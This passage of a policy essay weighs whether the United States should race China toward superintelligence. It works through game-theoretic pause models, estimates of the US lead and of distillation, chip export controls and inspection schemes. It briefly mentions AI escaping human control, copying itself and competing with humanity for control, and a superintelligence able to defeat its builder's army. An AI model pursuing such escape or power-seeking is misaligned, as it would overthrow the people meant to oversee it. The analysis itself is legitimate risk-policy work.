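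*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1,

and beside a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

Both thresholds rise with *q*. The stronger the rival, the worse a catastrophe must look before a state should pause. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these values:

| State | Lowest *C* at which it pauses if the rival pauses | Lowest *C* at which it pauses even if the rival races |
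|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader by 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Laggard by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The negative number means that the leader would pause when its rival does, even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing. The leader would probably win anyway, so it has little to gain by taking a 15% risk.

#### What this means when the rival is faster

A rival can be faster because it is ahead, or because it is behind but catching up by cutting corners. If it is ahead, the argument for racing is strong. A state that is 0.2 behind a racing rival should pause only if it thinks the difference in value between losing and a catastrophe is more than 16 times the difference between winning and losing.

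The argument for racing is much weaker if the rival is behind. A leader that pauses while the laggard races still has a 62% chance of winning, and if it wins, its system is safe. Pausing becomes the leader's better choice once *C* reaches 1.4. Trump's claim that the United States is leading therefore weakens the case for an American race. But this holds only for a clear lead, because at parity *C* must reach 8.9 before pausing is better. The gap in the model is also in abstract units, so an estimate that Chinese developers are some months behind cannot be entered directly into the formula.

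#### Four worlds

The thresholds produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds.

| World | What the states do | *C* when they are level | *C* when the gap is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what they expect | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
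| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

American opponents of a pause fear subversion, in which a careful leader slows down and the laggard becomes more likely to win. In the model, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The leader accepts this because racing would replace a safe win with one that carries its own 15% risk.

A clear lead can also remove the need for trust. At *C* = 5, two equal states can hold back only if they trust each other, but with a gap of 0.2 the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

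How much equal states need to trust each other depends heavily on *C*. At *C* = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will too. At *C* = 5, 20% is enough. Governments that regard a catastrophe as only somewhat worse than defeat would therefore need very good inspections, but poor ones could be enough for those that regard it as far worse.

Two changes make restraint easier. If losing is less bad (*W* = 0.7), the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

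Roussel and colleagues think governments' estimates of *C* are rising, so a moratorium may be closer than most people assume. They cite the open letters of 2023, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the new AI safety institutes. This argument is the weakest part of the paper. Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it includes an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked on his first day back in office. In the model, only the two governments' own estimates of *C* matter, and public alarm changes those slowly if at all.

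### Testing the model

The 15% risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys in which the typical estimate of the chance of extinction was about 5% and an older estimate for bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. Those surveys asked about advanced AI in general and did not compare racing with careful development. The model also assumes that pausing removes the entire risk.

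Changing the 15% has an odd effect, because the formulas use *s* for the boost from racing as well as for the danger. For equal states, the thresholds become:

| Risk if a racing state wins | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

Greater danger makes it easier for the states to pause together but much harder for one to pause alone. This happens because, in the model, a more dangerous method is also a faster one. In reality, a more dangerous method might save very little time, and a state would then have less to fear from a rival that used it.

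In the model, the states also choose only once. Real governments can pause for six months, watch what the rival does and resume, which makes a trial pause less risky than in the model. But a rival can promise to pause, then secretly resume work. The paper suggests that in a longer game, pausing would probably make sense until the gain from more safety work fell below the gain from moving first.

The model omits the option of continuing with more safety, an important gap that its authors acknowledge. This option is roughly what Amodei means by pacing, and the formulas can accommodate it. If a state could also choose careful development with a 5% risk, a joint pause between equals would be stable only if *C* were at least 2.9. Below that, each state could gain by switching to careful development. At *C* = 2.5, it would be stable for both states to develop carefully, and both would do better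 than in a race, though worse than in a joint pause. Pacing could therefore last in some cases where a halt would not.

The model's "pause" is closer to pacing than to a halt. In the formulas, a pausing state can still build superintelligence first, which it could not do if it had really halted. If a pausing state had no chance of winning, it could never gain by pausing while its rival raced, however large *C* was, because the rival's project would bring the same 15% risk either way and racing would at least offer a chance to win. The low threshold of 1.4 for a leader therefore supports careful development by the country in front but not a halt by one country alone, though a joint halt could still be stable.

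### If the rival is already racing

The RAND model, by Abraham and colleagues, is even simpler. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of AGI. Reaching AGI first is worth *V*₁ and reaching it second is worth *V*₂. If only one country accelerates, the other still arrives first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

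The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*V*₁ − *V*₂) > *c*,

and in a trust game if the left side is smaller than *c*. The left side is what a country gains by accelerating. With invented values of 10 for arriving first, 2 for arriving second and 20% for *x*, it equals 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. If both countries think the danger costs them more than 2.4, they can hold back together. If they think it costs less, each will accelerate whatever the other does.

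In both RAND's model and the one by Roussel and colleagues, shared fear can turn a dilemma into a trust game. But if a rival is already racing, a country in RAND's model should always race too, because it suffers the full loss *c* either way and gains nothing from restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint can still be worthwhile, because a careful country may arrive first and prevent the catastrophe.

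Much of the dispute about unilateral restraint depends on how much danger a country adds by racing when its rival races anyway. Abraham and colleagues note that their result would change if two racing countries created more danger than one. With the numbers above, restraint would be the better choice against a racing rival once the country's own racing added more than 2.4 to the cost. A country that already has most of the chips and researchers probably adds a great deal of danger, while one far behind adds little unless the leader speeds up in response.

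RAND also studies a version with many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. If it doesn't arrive, both countries collect ordinary returns from the AI they have. With *c* = 1 in the example, accelerating gains a country 1.4 overall. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, joint restraint is stable as long as it earns each country at least 0.16 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 1.4 more per round, about nine times as much. Agreement therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, because fewer ordinary returns are left to protect. The signs that AI research is speeding up are a reason to seek an agreement early.

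The RAND model assumes that both countries want the same thing and see the same risks. The paper cites evidence that the United States concentrates on building frontier models and China on spreading their use through its economy. If that is right, arriving first may be worth less to China than to the United States, which would lower China's incentive to accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND study, finds that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

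### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the race argument but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. In their view, superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved too suddenly for rivals to catch up or interfere, and if it could also defeat nuclear deterrence. They see three consequences.

The most immediate risk is war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent to a rival's project has a strong reason to stop that project before it succeeds. China might not attack an American project if it did not understand what superintelligence would do, but then it would not be racing either. The project could try to stay secret, but that is hard when it needs enormous data centres. China might also hold off if it believed it could win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have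 no spare time for safety. Spying makes the problem worse, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the model weights, and would have more reason to use force if it could not steal them.

Losing control would also be more dangerous, because a system that could beat every army in the world could beat the army of the country that built it. The sudden improvement that gives the advantage also leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

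Finally, if the United States won, the few people who controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too, which would make a coup much easier. This matters because advocates of racing usually say they want to protect democracy from authoritarian rule.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who expects a sudden and overwhelming advantage, but less so to someone who expects a large advantage to build up over several years. Katzke and Futerman answer that rivals could then see it coming and keep up. That is plausible for military technology in general, but a country without the necessary chips might be unable to keep up even with warning.

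"Self-defeating" is also too strong a word, as the paper's own example shows. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which would end in loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. It could change its mind if it came to believe that China's chance was below 10%, perhaps because of an agreement with inspections. It should also hold back if all of the 20% were domination and it thought domination less than half as bad as losing control.

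The better conclusion is that racing is a poor choice unless the rival is likely to race. This makes the situation a trust game, as Katzke and Futerman claim. They also argue that rational states would need only modest inspections and hardly any enforcement, since neither would want to cheat. The calculations above support this only when both governments see a catastrophe as far worse than defeat. If one government thinks the danger is exaggerated, it will want to cheat, and the other government will know that.

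### Three dangers, and the replies of those who favour racing

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues set out three dangers of a race. Leonard Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one by Roussel and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

**Losing the race.** At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, at least in public. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States. If American leaders convince China that a race is under way, China may join it.

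**War.** A race could lead nuclear states to let AI make launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Military AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis thinking they would win. Taiwan, where a crisis is already possible, makes much of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues concede that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over an AI programme. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

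**Loss of control.** A race takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy. It also gives the decision to the least cautious developer. Suppose ten developers each judge independently whether a dangerous system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly saying yes. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 65%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws the opposite lesson from the risk of losing control. He wrote in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make superintelligence safe, then negotiate a safety agreement from a position of strength. The model by Roussel and colleagues partly supports this view, since a clear leader is best able to be careful. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would, and they think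 China might attack before the United States could build superintelligence. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

Another reply is that China will keep developing advanced AI whatever the United States does. Alibaba's plans are some evidence for this, since they show that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence. They don't show that the Chinese state would cut corners to get there first. The race argument depends on that stronger claim, because a rival that continues carefully is much less dangerous and less likely to get there first.

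The political scientist Graham Allison has written that the United States can "compete—and win". Even if he is right, coming first is not a victory if the winner cannot control the AI it has built. His claim addresses only the risk of losing the race.

Some scholars question how much a race would threaten peace. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. If so, war is less likely, and so is a decisive advantage, which gives countries less reason to race. Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI could make relations between states more stable. Her chapter appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), whose contributors disagree about whether the greater danger lies in the race or in the uncertain period before AGI. If it lies in the uncertain period, getting through that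 period quickly has some appeal. But moving quickly also leaves less time to learn how to control AGI, so her argument is strongest for people who think control will be easy.

A country can also reduce the danger without settling who is right about the race. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States publish its solutions to alignment problems, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But any alignment research that also makes models more capable would help the rival catch up. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare for whatever happens instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI systems more resilient and develop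 defences against its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. In the models' terms, good defences lower the winner's advantage *W*, so a country loses less by being careful even if its rival is not.

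## How much of its lead over China the United States would lose by slowing

In the models of the race, a clear leader can be careful and still stay ahead. Whether this applies to the United States depends on how large its lead is and how much of it slowing down would lose. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, combined the existing estimates and concluded that the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it. If that is right, Congress could regulate American developers without waiting for an agreement with China.

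### Measuring the lead

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models first performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to match today's best American model. Published figures are usually backward-looking, because researchers can calculate them from past test scores. Estimating the forward-looking gap requires forecasting China's chips, talent and research, but that gap matters more if the United States slows down.

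Epoch AI measures the backward-looking gap, which is the time between a Chinese model's release and the earlier date when an American model first reached the same score. It uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 when it was released on 1 December 2025, so its gap is the time since an American model first reached 144.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released ten days later, scored 152.0. Each score has a margin of error of roughly three to five points, so any single comparison is imprecise.

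The figure also depends on when companies release their models. *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, after four American companies had released new models.

Other estimates are close to Epoch's but differ on the trend. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as American-style closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and to American models they could copy. Seven months is a reasonable central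 figure, but the evidence does not clearly show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says that the performance gap "has effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Both can be right, because Stanford compares scores at one moment while Epoch compares dates, and a lead of several months may amount to only a few points on a test where scores rise slowly.

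All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American developers often keep their best models unreleased for months, while ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to its estimate of the American lead, bringing it to about nine months. The adjustment probably goes in the right direction, but its size is one author's judgement. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China has unreleased models too, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

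### How Chinese developers benefit from American progress

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, and calls the benefit "drafting". The best-documented form is distillation, which means prompting one model to produce outputs that can be used to train another, as Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee.

Distillation is attractive because it replaces an expensive part of training. American developers now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a hard mathematical problem many times before it finds a method that works. A developer who distils that model can train another model on the finished solution.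 DeepSeek raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8% by training it on 800,000 examples from the company's own strongest model.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. These are Anthropic's own counts of what it judged to be distillation, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Toner calls distillation a breach of the American companies' terms of service. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends it as widely accepted in the industry.

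MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. AI research is mostly software work, so a Chinese developer that copies this skill can use it to speed up its own research.

Other benefits would continue even if distillation stopped. American developers pay high prices for new training data and simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, and months later the sellers often offer the same material to others for much less. Methods also spread through publications, conversation and sometimes theft. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published limited information.

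Knowing that a method works also makes it easier to reproduce. In a January discussion translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, the Tencent researcher Yao Shunyu said that Chinese teams can usually work out a method within months once somebody has proved it possible. He thought too few of them were willing to bet on unproven ideas.

Finally, Chinese developers use American chips. They cannot buy Nvidia's best chips directly, but they can rent them in other countries, mostly Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them and fly home with it.

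### How much distillation is worth

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has estimated how much of the American advantage China recovers by copying. ChinaTalk reports its reasoning in three steps:

1. The leading American developers have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capability has grown with compute in the past, this should give the United States a lead of about 13 months.
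3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch observes.

Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so the lead depends on how many times one would have to double China's compute to match America's. Sixteen is four doublings, and 13 months divided by four is 3.25 months per doubling. As a formula,

lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute) months.

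Recovering 6.5 months then equals two doublings. This agrees with 80,000 Hours' claim that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips.

The third step is the least certain, because the institute had to calibrate it against scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, Hindustan Times reported. But his figure may not be an independent check, since he also writes for the Institute for Progress. He co-wrote *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which in August recommended ways to extend the American lead.

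Some specialists think distillation matters less. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a good start in learning to reason but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Brookings also says that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have published their own innovations. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, finds that distillation helps most with skills that a developer has not yet built the means to train.

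If the sceptics are right, something else must explain how Chinese developers stay within seven months of American ones on a sixteenth of the compute, most obviously more efficient use of their chips. ChinaTalk doubts this, because developers with more compute can run more experiments and should find more improvements. It grants that China has produced some important improvements, especially in efficiency, but American developers can adopt those too.

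The next year should provide better evidence of how much distillation narrows the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. If that lasts and the Institute for Progress is right, the gap should widen by several months. If the gap stays at about seven months, distillation probably narrowed it by less than the institute thought.

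The fall may not last. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Whoever runs a coding agent can also still see its actions, even when its reasoning is hidden. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

### If a law reduced American compute

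If a pacing law halved the compute that American developers could use while China's stayed the same, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 16 to eight, and the lead from compute would shrink by 3.25 months. The remaining lead would depend on whether distillation lets China recover a fixed 6.5 months or half of whatever lead there is.

| American compute | Ratio to China's | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation recovers 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
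|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Halved | 8 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| Cut to a quarter | 4 | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last column is more plausible for deep cuts, because a developer gains little from copying a model that is barely better than its own. If two months are added for unreleased models, the United States would keep a lead of about five to seven months after a halving. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that such restrictions would eliminate a good part of the lead but not all of it.

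The calculation assumes that compute produces capability at a steady rate and that the law makes only one cut. A permanent cap would reduce the American lead much more. If American compute stayed at its present level while China's doubled every year, China would catch up in four years.

The ratio is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of only about seven. At 3.25 months per doubling, that implies a lead from compute of about nine months instead of 13. The ratio of 16 is probably the better guide to frontier development, because it compares leading developers rather than whole countries, whose chips also have many other uses.

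Faster Chinese chip production could invalidate the calculation, but that looks unlikely in the next two years. Epoch expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

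Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines several other advantages that could in theory make up for Chinese developers' lack of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity is no use to a developer without chips. China also trains many AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

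If American developers halted altogether, the same figures suggest that Chinese developers could copy the existing American models and might match them in about seven months. To go further, they would have to work without a leader to follow, and ChinaTalk puts them 13 to 14 months behind if they had to rely on themselves. China would therefore probably overtake the United States between seven and 14 months into the halt. That is later than the published gap suggests, but far too soon for the United States to keep its lead if it halted alone for several years.

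### If American companies released models later

ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring companies to test new models for longer before release. Companies would keep improving their models internally, so this is not pacing. The United States would lose less of its lead than under pacing, because Chinese developers cannot distil a model they cannot use.

Suppose the true lead is nine months and American companies already hold back their models for two, so the gap between released models is seven. An extra six months of testing would make released American models eight months older than the best internal ones. The remaining gap between released models would depend on how much the wait slows China.

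| Progress China loses | True lead | Gap between released models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 15 months | 7 months |

In the first row, China would seem to have almost caught up even though the true lead had not changed. Newspapers would report that the American lead had collapsed, and Congress might repeal a rule that had not reduced it. ChinaTalk's illustration corresponds to the last row, where China loses about six months of progress by going six months without new models. ChinaTalk concludes more cautiously that a delay would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it.

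The last row assumes that China depends heavily on new American models and cannot get them another way. But resellers could sell the early access that a company gives selected customers, and a thief who stole the model weights would not have to wait for a release. A release delay therefore works best with strict security. Even so, many people confidently predict that delayed or limited releases will end large-scale distillation, according to Interconnected, a newsletter whose author recently visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories.

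Like any rule that covers only releases, the delay also leaves the dangers of internal use untouched.

### If a Chinese laboratory automated its research first

Neither calculation accounts for AI speeding up AI research, which METR thinks is already happening at Anthropic. If a law held American developers to their present pace while a Chinese laboratory doubled its own, China would gain a month on the United States every month and close a nine-month gap in nine months.

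Chinese developers are working on using AI to speed up AI research. MiniMax says its M2.7 model ran reinforcement learning experiments and learned from the results. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, warns that distillation lets Chinese developers make gains just before AI begins to accelerate research, when those gains will matter most.

China's shortage of chips should also slow its automation of AI research, because a developer needs compute both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* that the constraints "do still bite", despite Chinese skill with scarce hardware. American developers also have stronger models to do the work. An American laboratory is therefore more likely than a Chinese one to automate its research first, unless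 American law restricts this use of AI for a long time. A 75-day waiting period is much less likely than a ban to let a Chinese laboratory get there first.

How much a lost month matters depends on what a country could do with it. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months is almost meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to put new AI to use. That is a good reason to worry less about losing three months at today's pace, but it would no longer hold if AI research accelerated so much that three months brought a decisive change.

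### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The race argument depends on whether China would take dangerous risks to build superintelligence first.

Beijing wants to lead in AI. American intelligence agencies concluded in their annual threat assessment of March 2026 that China aims to replace the United States as the global leader by 2030, The Cipher Brief reported. In September a senior Chinese official called AI the main battleground of the US-China rivalry, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. But a country can lead in AI by having the most widely used products or the best factory robots. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the two countries' aims differ so much that it is hard to speak of a race. Brookings notes that Chinese companies prioritize adoption, at home and abroad.

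#### The *Qiushi* article

In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and which threatens human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But according to the post, the article may express only the journal's own view and does not call for a slowdown, and some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

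China's internet regulator had already written in 2025 that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control. These statements strongly suggest that Chinese leaders have at least considered the danger.

But they have not slowed development. In the same July speech, Xi objected to countries that stretch national security too far in AI, which Mint read as a criticism of American chip controls. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that an existential threat seemed remote while they were still months behind. Qian suggested to Mint that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous systems than their Chinese counterparts do. If so, Chinese concern may grow, though late, as Chinese models improve.

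#### What Chinese laboratories say

Chinese developers speak openly about recursive self-improvement. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called it "a very plain idea". Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), sees it as both a critical route to AGI and a risk to human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). In September Z.ai said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system".

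That month researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions also published a five-stage plan. It starts with an AI carrying out improvements that people have designed, and ends with an AI that keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. The researchers gave no timetable and said that developers would need strict safeguards, including verified environments for testing each update before using it.

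jacquesthibs sums up the mood as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but think much less about superintelligence. This is a reasonable reading of the public statements. It is only partly reassuring, because a laboratory that fully automates its research might reach superintelligence without having made it a goal.

American progress also influences what Chinese companies try to build. A source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. According to the newsletter, Chinese equivalents of new American models tend to appear four to six months later. If this pattern holds, slower American development would give Chinese companies fewer new ideas and fewer models to copy.

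Some in China want to end this dependence. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that he thinks distillation can at best keep closing the gap with rivals and is unlikely to let ByteDance surpass them. The Information gave a different reason, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.

The public evidence therefore suggests that China is racing to catch up and, increasingly, to automate research. It does not show a state programme to build superintelligence whatever the expense or risk. Such a programme could be secret, but it would need large numbers of advanced chips, which are China's main shortage.

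### Do export controls buy time?

Supporters of pacing often want to combine it with tighter controls on chips. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks". In the formula above, halving China's compute adds 3.25 months to the lead, which offsets the loss from halving America's. If both were halved, the American lead from compute would stay at 13 months.

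The United States could tighten its chip controls further. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If China lost all of them, its compute would fall to about a third, which would add about five months to the American lead. The real gain would be smaller because controls cannot remove chips already in China.

Chip controls have had visible effects where governments enforced them. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without sanctions. After Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November 2026 that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly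 successful", though it benefits when its Chinese competitors lack chips.

But enforcement has often failed. Heim wrote in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (April 2025) that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made about three million chip components for Huawei through a Chinese front company. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. Its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so nobody knows precisely how well the controls work.

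Heim also explains why controls do not prevent China from building good models. A company with few chips can still concentrate them on one training run, but it will struggle to serve millions of customers or run many experiments. Controls should therefore do more to slow self-improvement, which requires a great many chips for experiments and AI researchers, than to prevent any single model.

Another objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks the controls give American companies only a handful of extra years and cannot stop Chinese chipmaking indefinitely. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China more chips so that Chinese developers keep using American technology, which would also earn Nvidia a great deal of money. DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei's chips. But pacing needs a few extra years, not a permanent advantage,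 and Epoch's figures suggest that Huawei will remain far behind for at least two of those years.

Controls also make it harder for the United States and China to trust each other on safety, because Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back. And a larger lead is useful only if the United States uses some of it to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big it would have to be, and none had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

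Congress could write an explicit threshold into a pacing law. For example, the law could relax its limits if an independent body estimated that the true lead had fallen below four months. That body would need access to unreleased American models and good intelligence on Chinese ones, because relying on public rankings alone could trigger the clause when the true lead had not changed.

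## Agreement and deterrence between rival states

A law that relaxed American limits on AI whenever the US lead over China shrank would keep the United States from falling behind, but it would give China no reason to slow down. An agreement on limits, with checks that each side keeps them, could restrain both countries. So could a threat by each to sabotage any attempt by the other to gain dominance through AI.

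### What inspectors would have to check

Inspections make a government more confident that its rival is holding back. In a trust game between equal states, that confidence may have to reach about 80% before restraint makes sense. Suppose the American government thinks there is a 50% chance that China would keep an agreement, and inspectors then find nothing wrong. If they would have caught cheating 75% of the time, the government's confidence rises to

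0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 80%.

If its confidence starts at only 20%, the inspectors must catch cheating about 94% of the time to have the same effect. Inspections between governments that deeply distrust each other therefore have to be very good, though not perfect. They also have to find cheating while there is still time to respond.

A country that accepts inspections still has secrets to protect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, describes an ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. An inspector who could copy an American model's weights, for example, would do more harm than good. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines five families of possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It concludes that states could verify many of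 them without speculative advances in technology, though some would take years of preparation.

In its *Summary* (2026) of its earlier research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says inspectors need to know where the chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do.

| What to check | Main methods | Available in late 2026? | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, counts on site | Mostly | Chips that left the records before the count |
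| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Yes | Small sites inside other buildings |
| Large training runs | Partial repetition of a run, monitoring devices on chips and networks | Partly built and little tested | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Purpose of a run | Review of code and data, interviews, whistleblowers, model tests | Partly | Research that looks like ordinary use |

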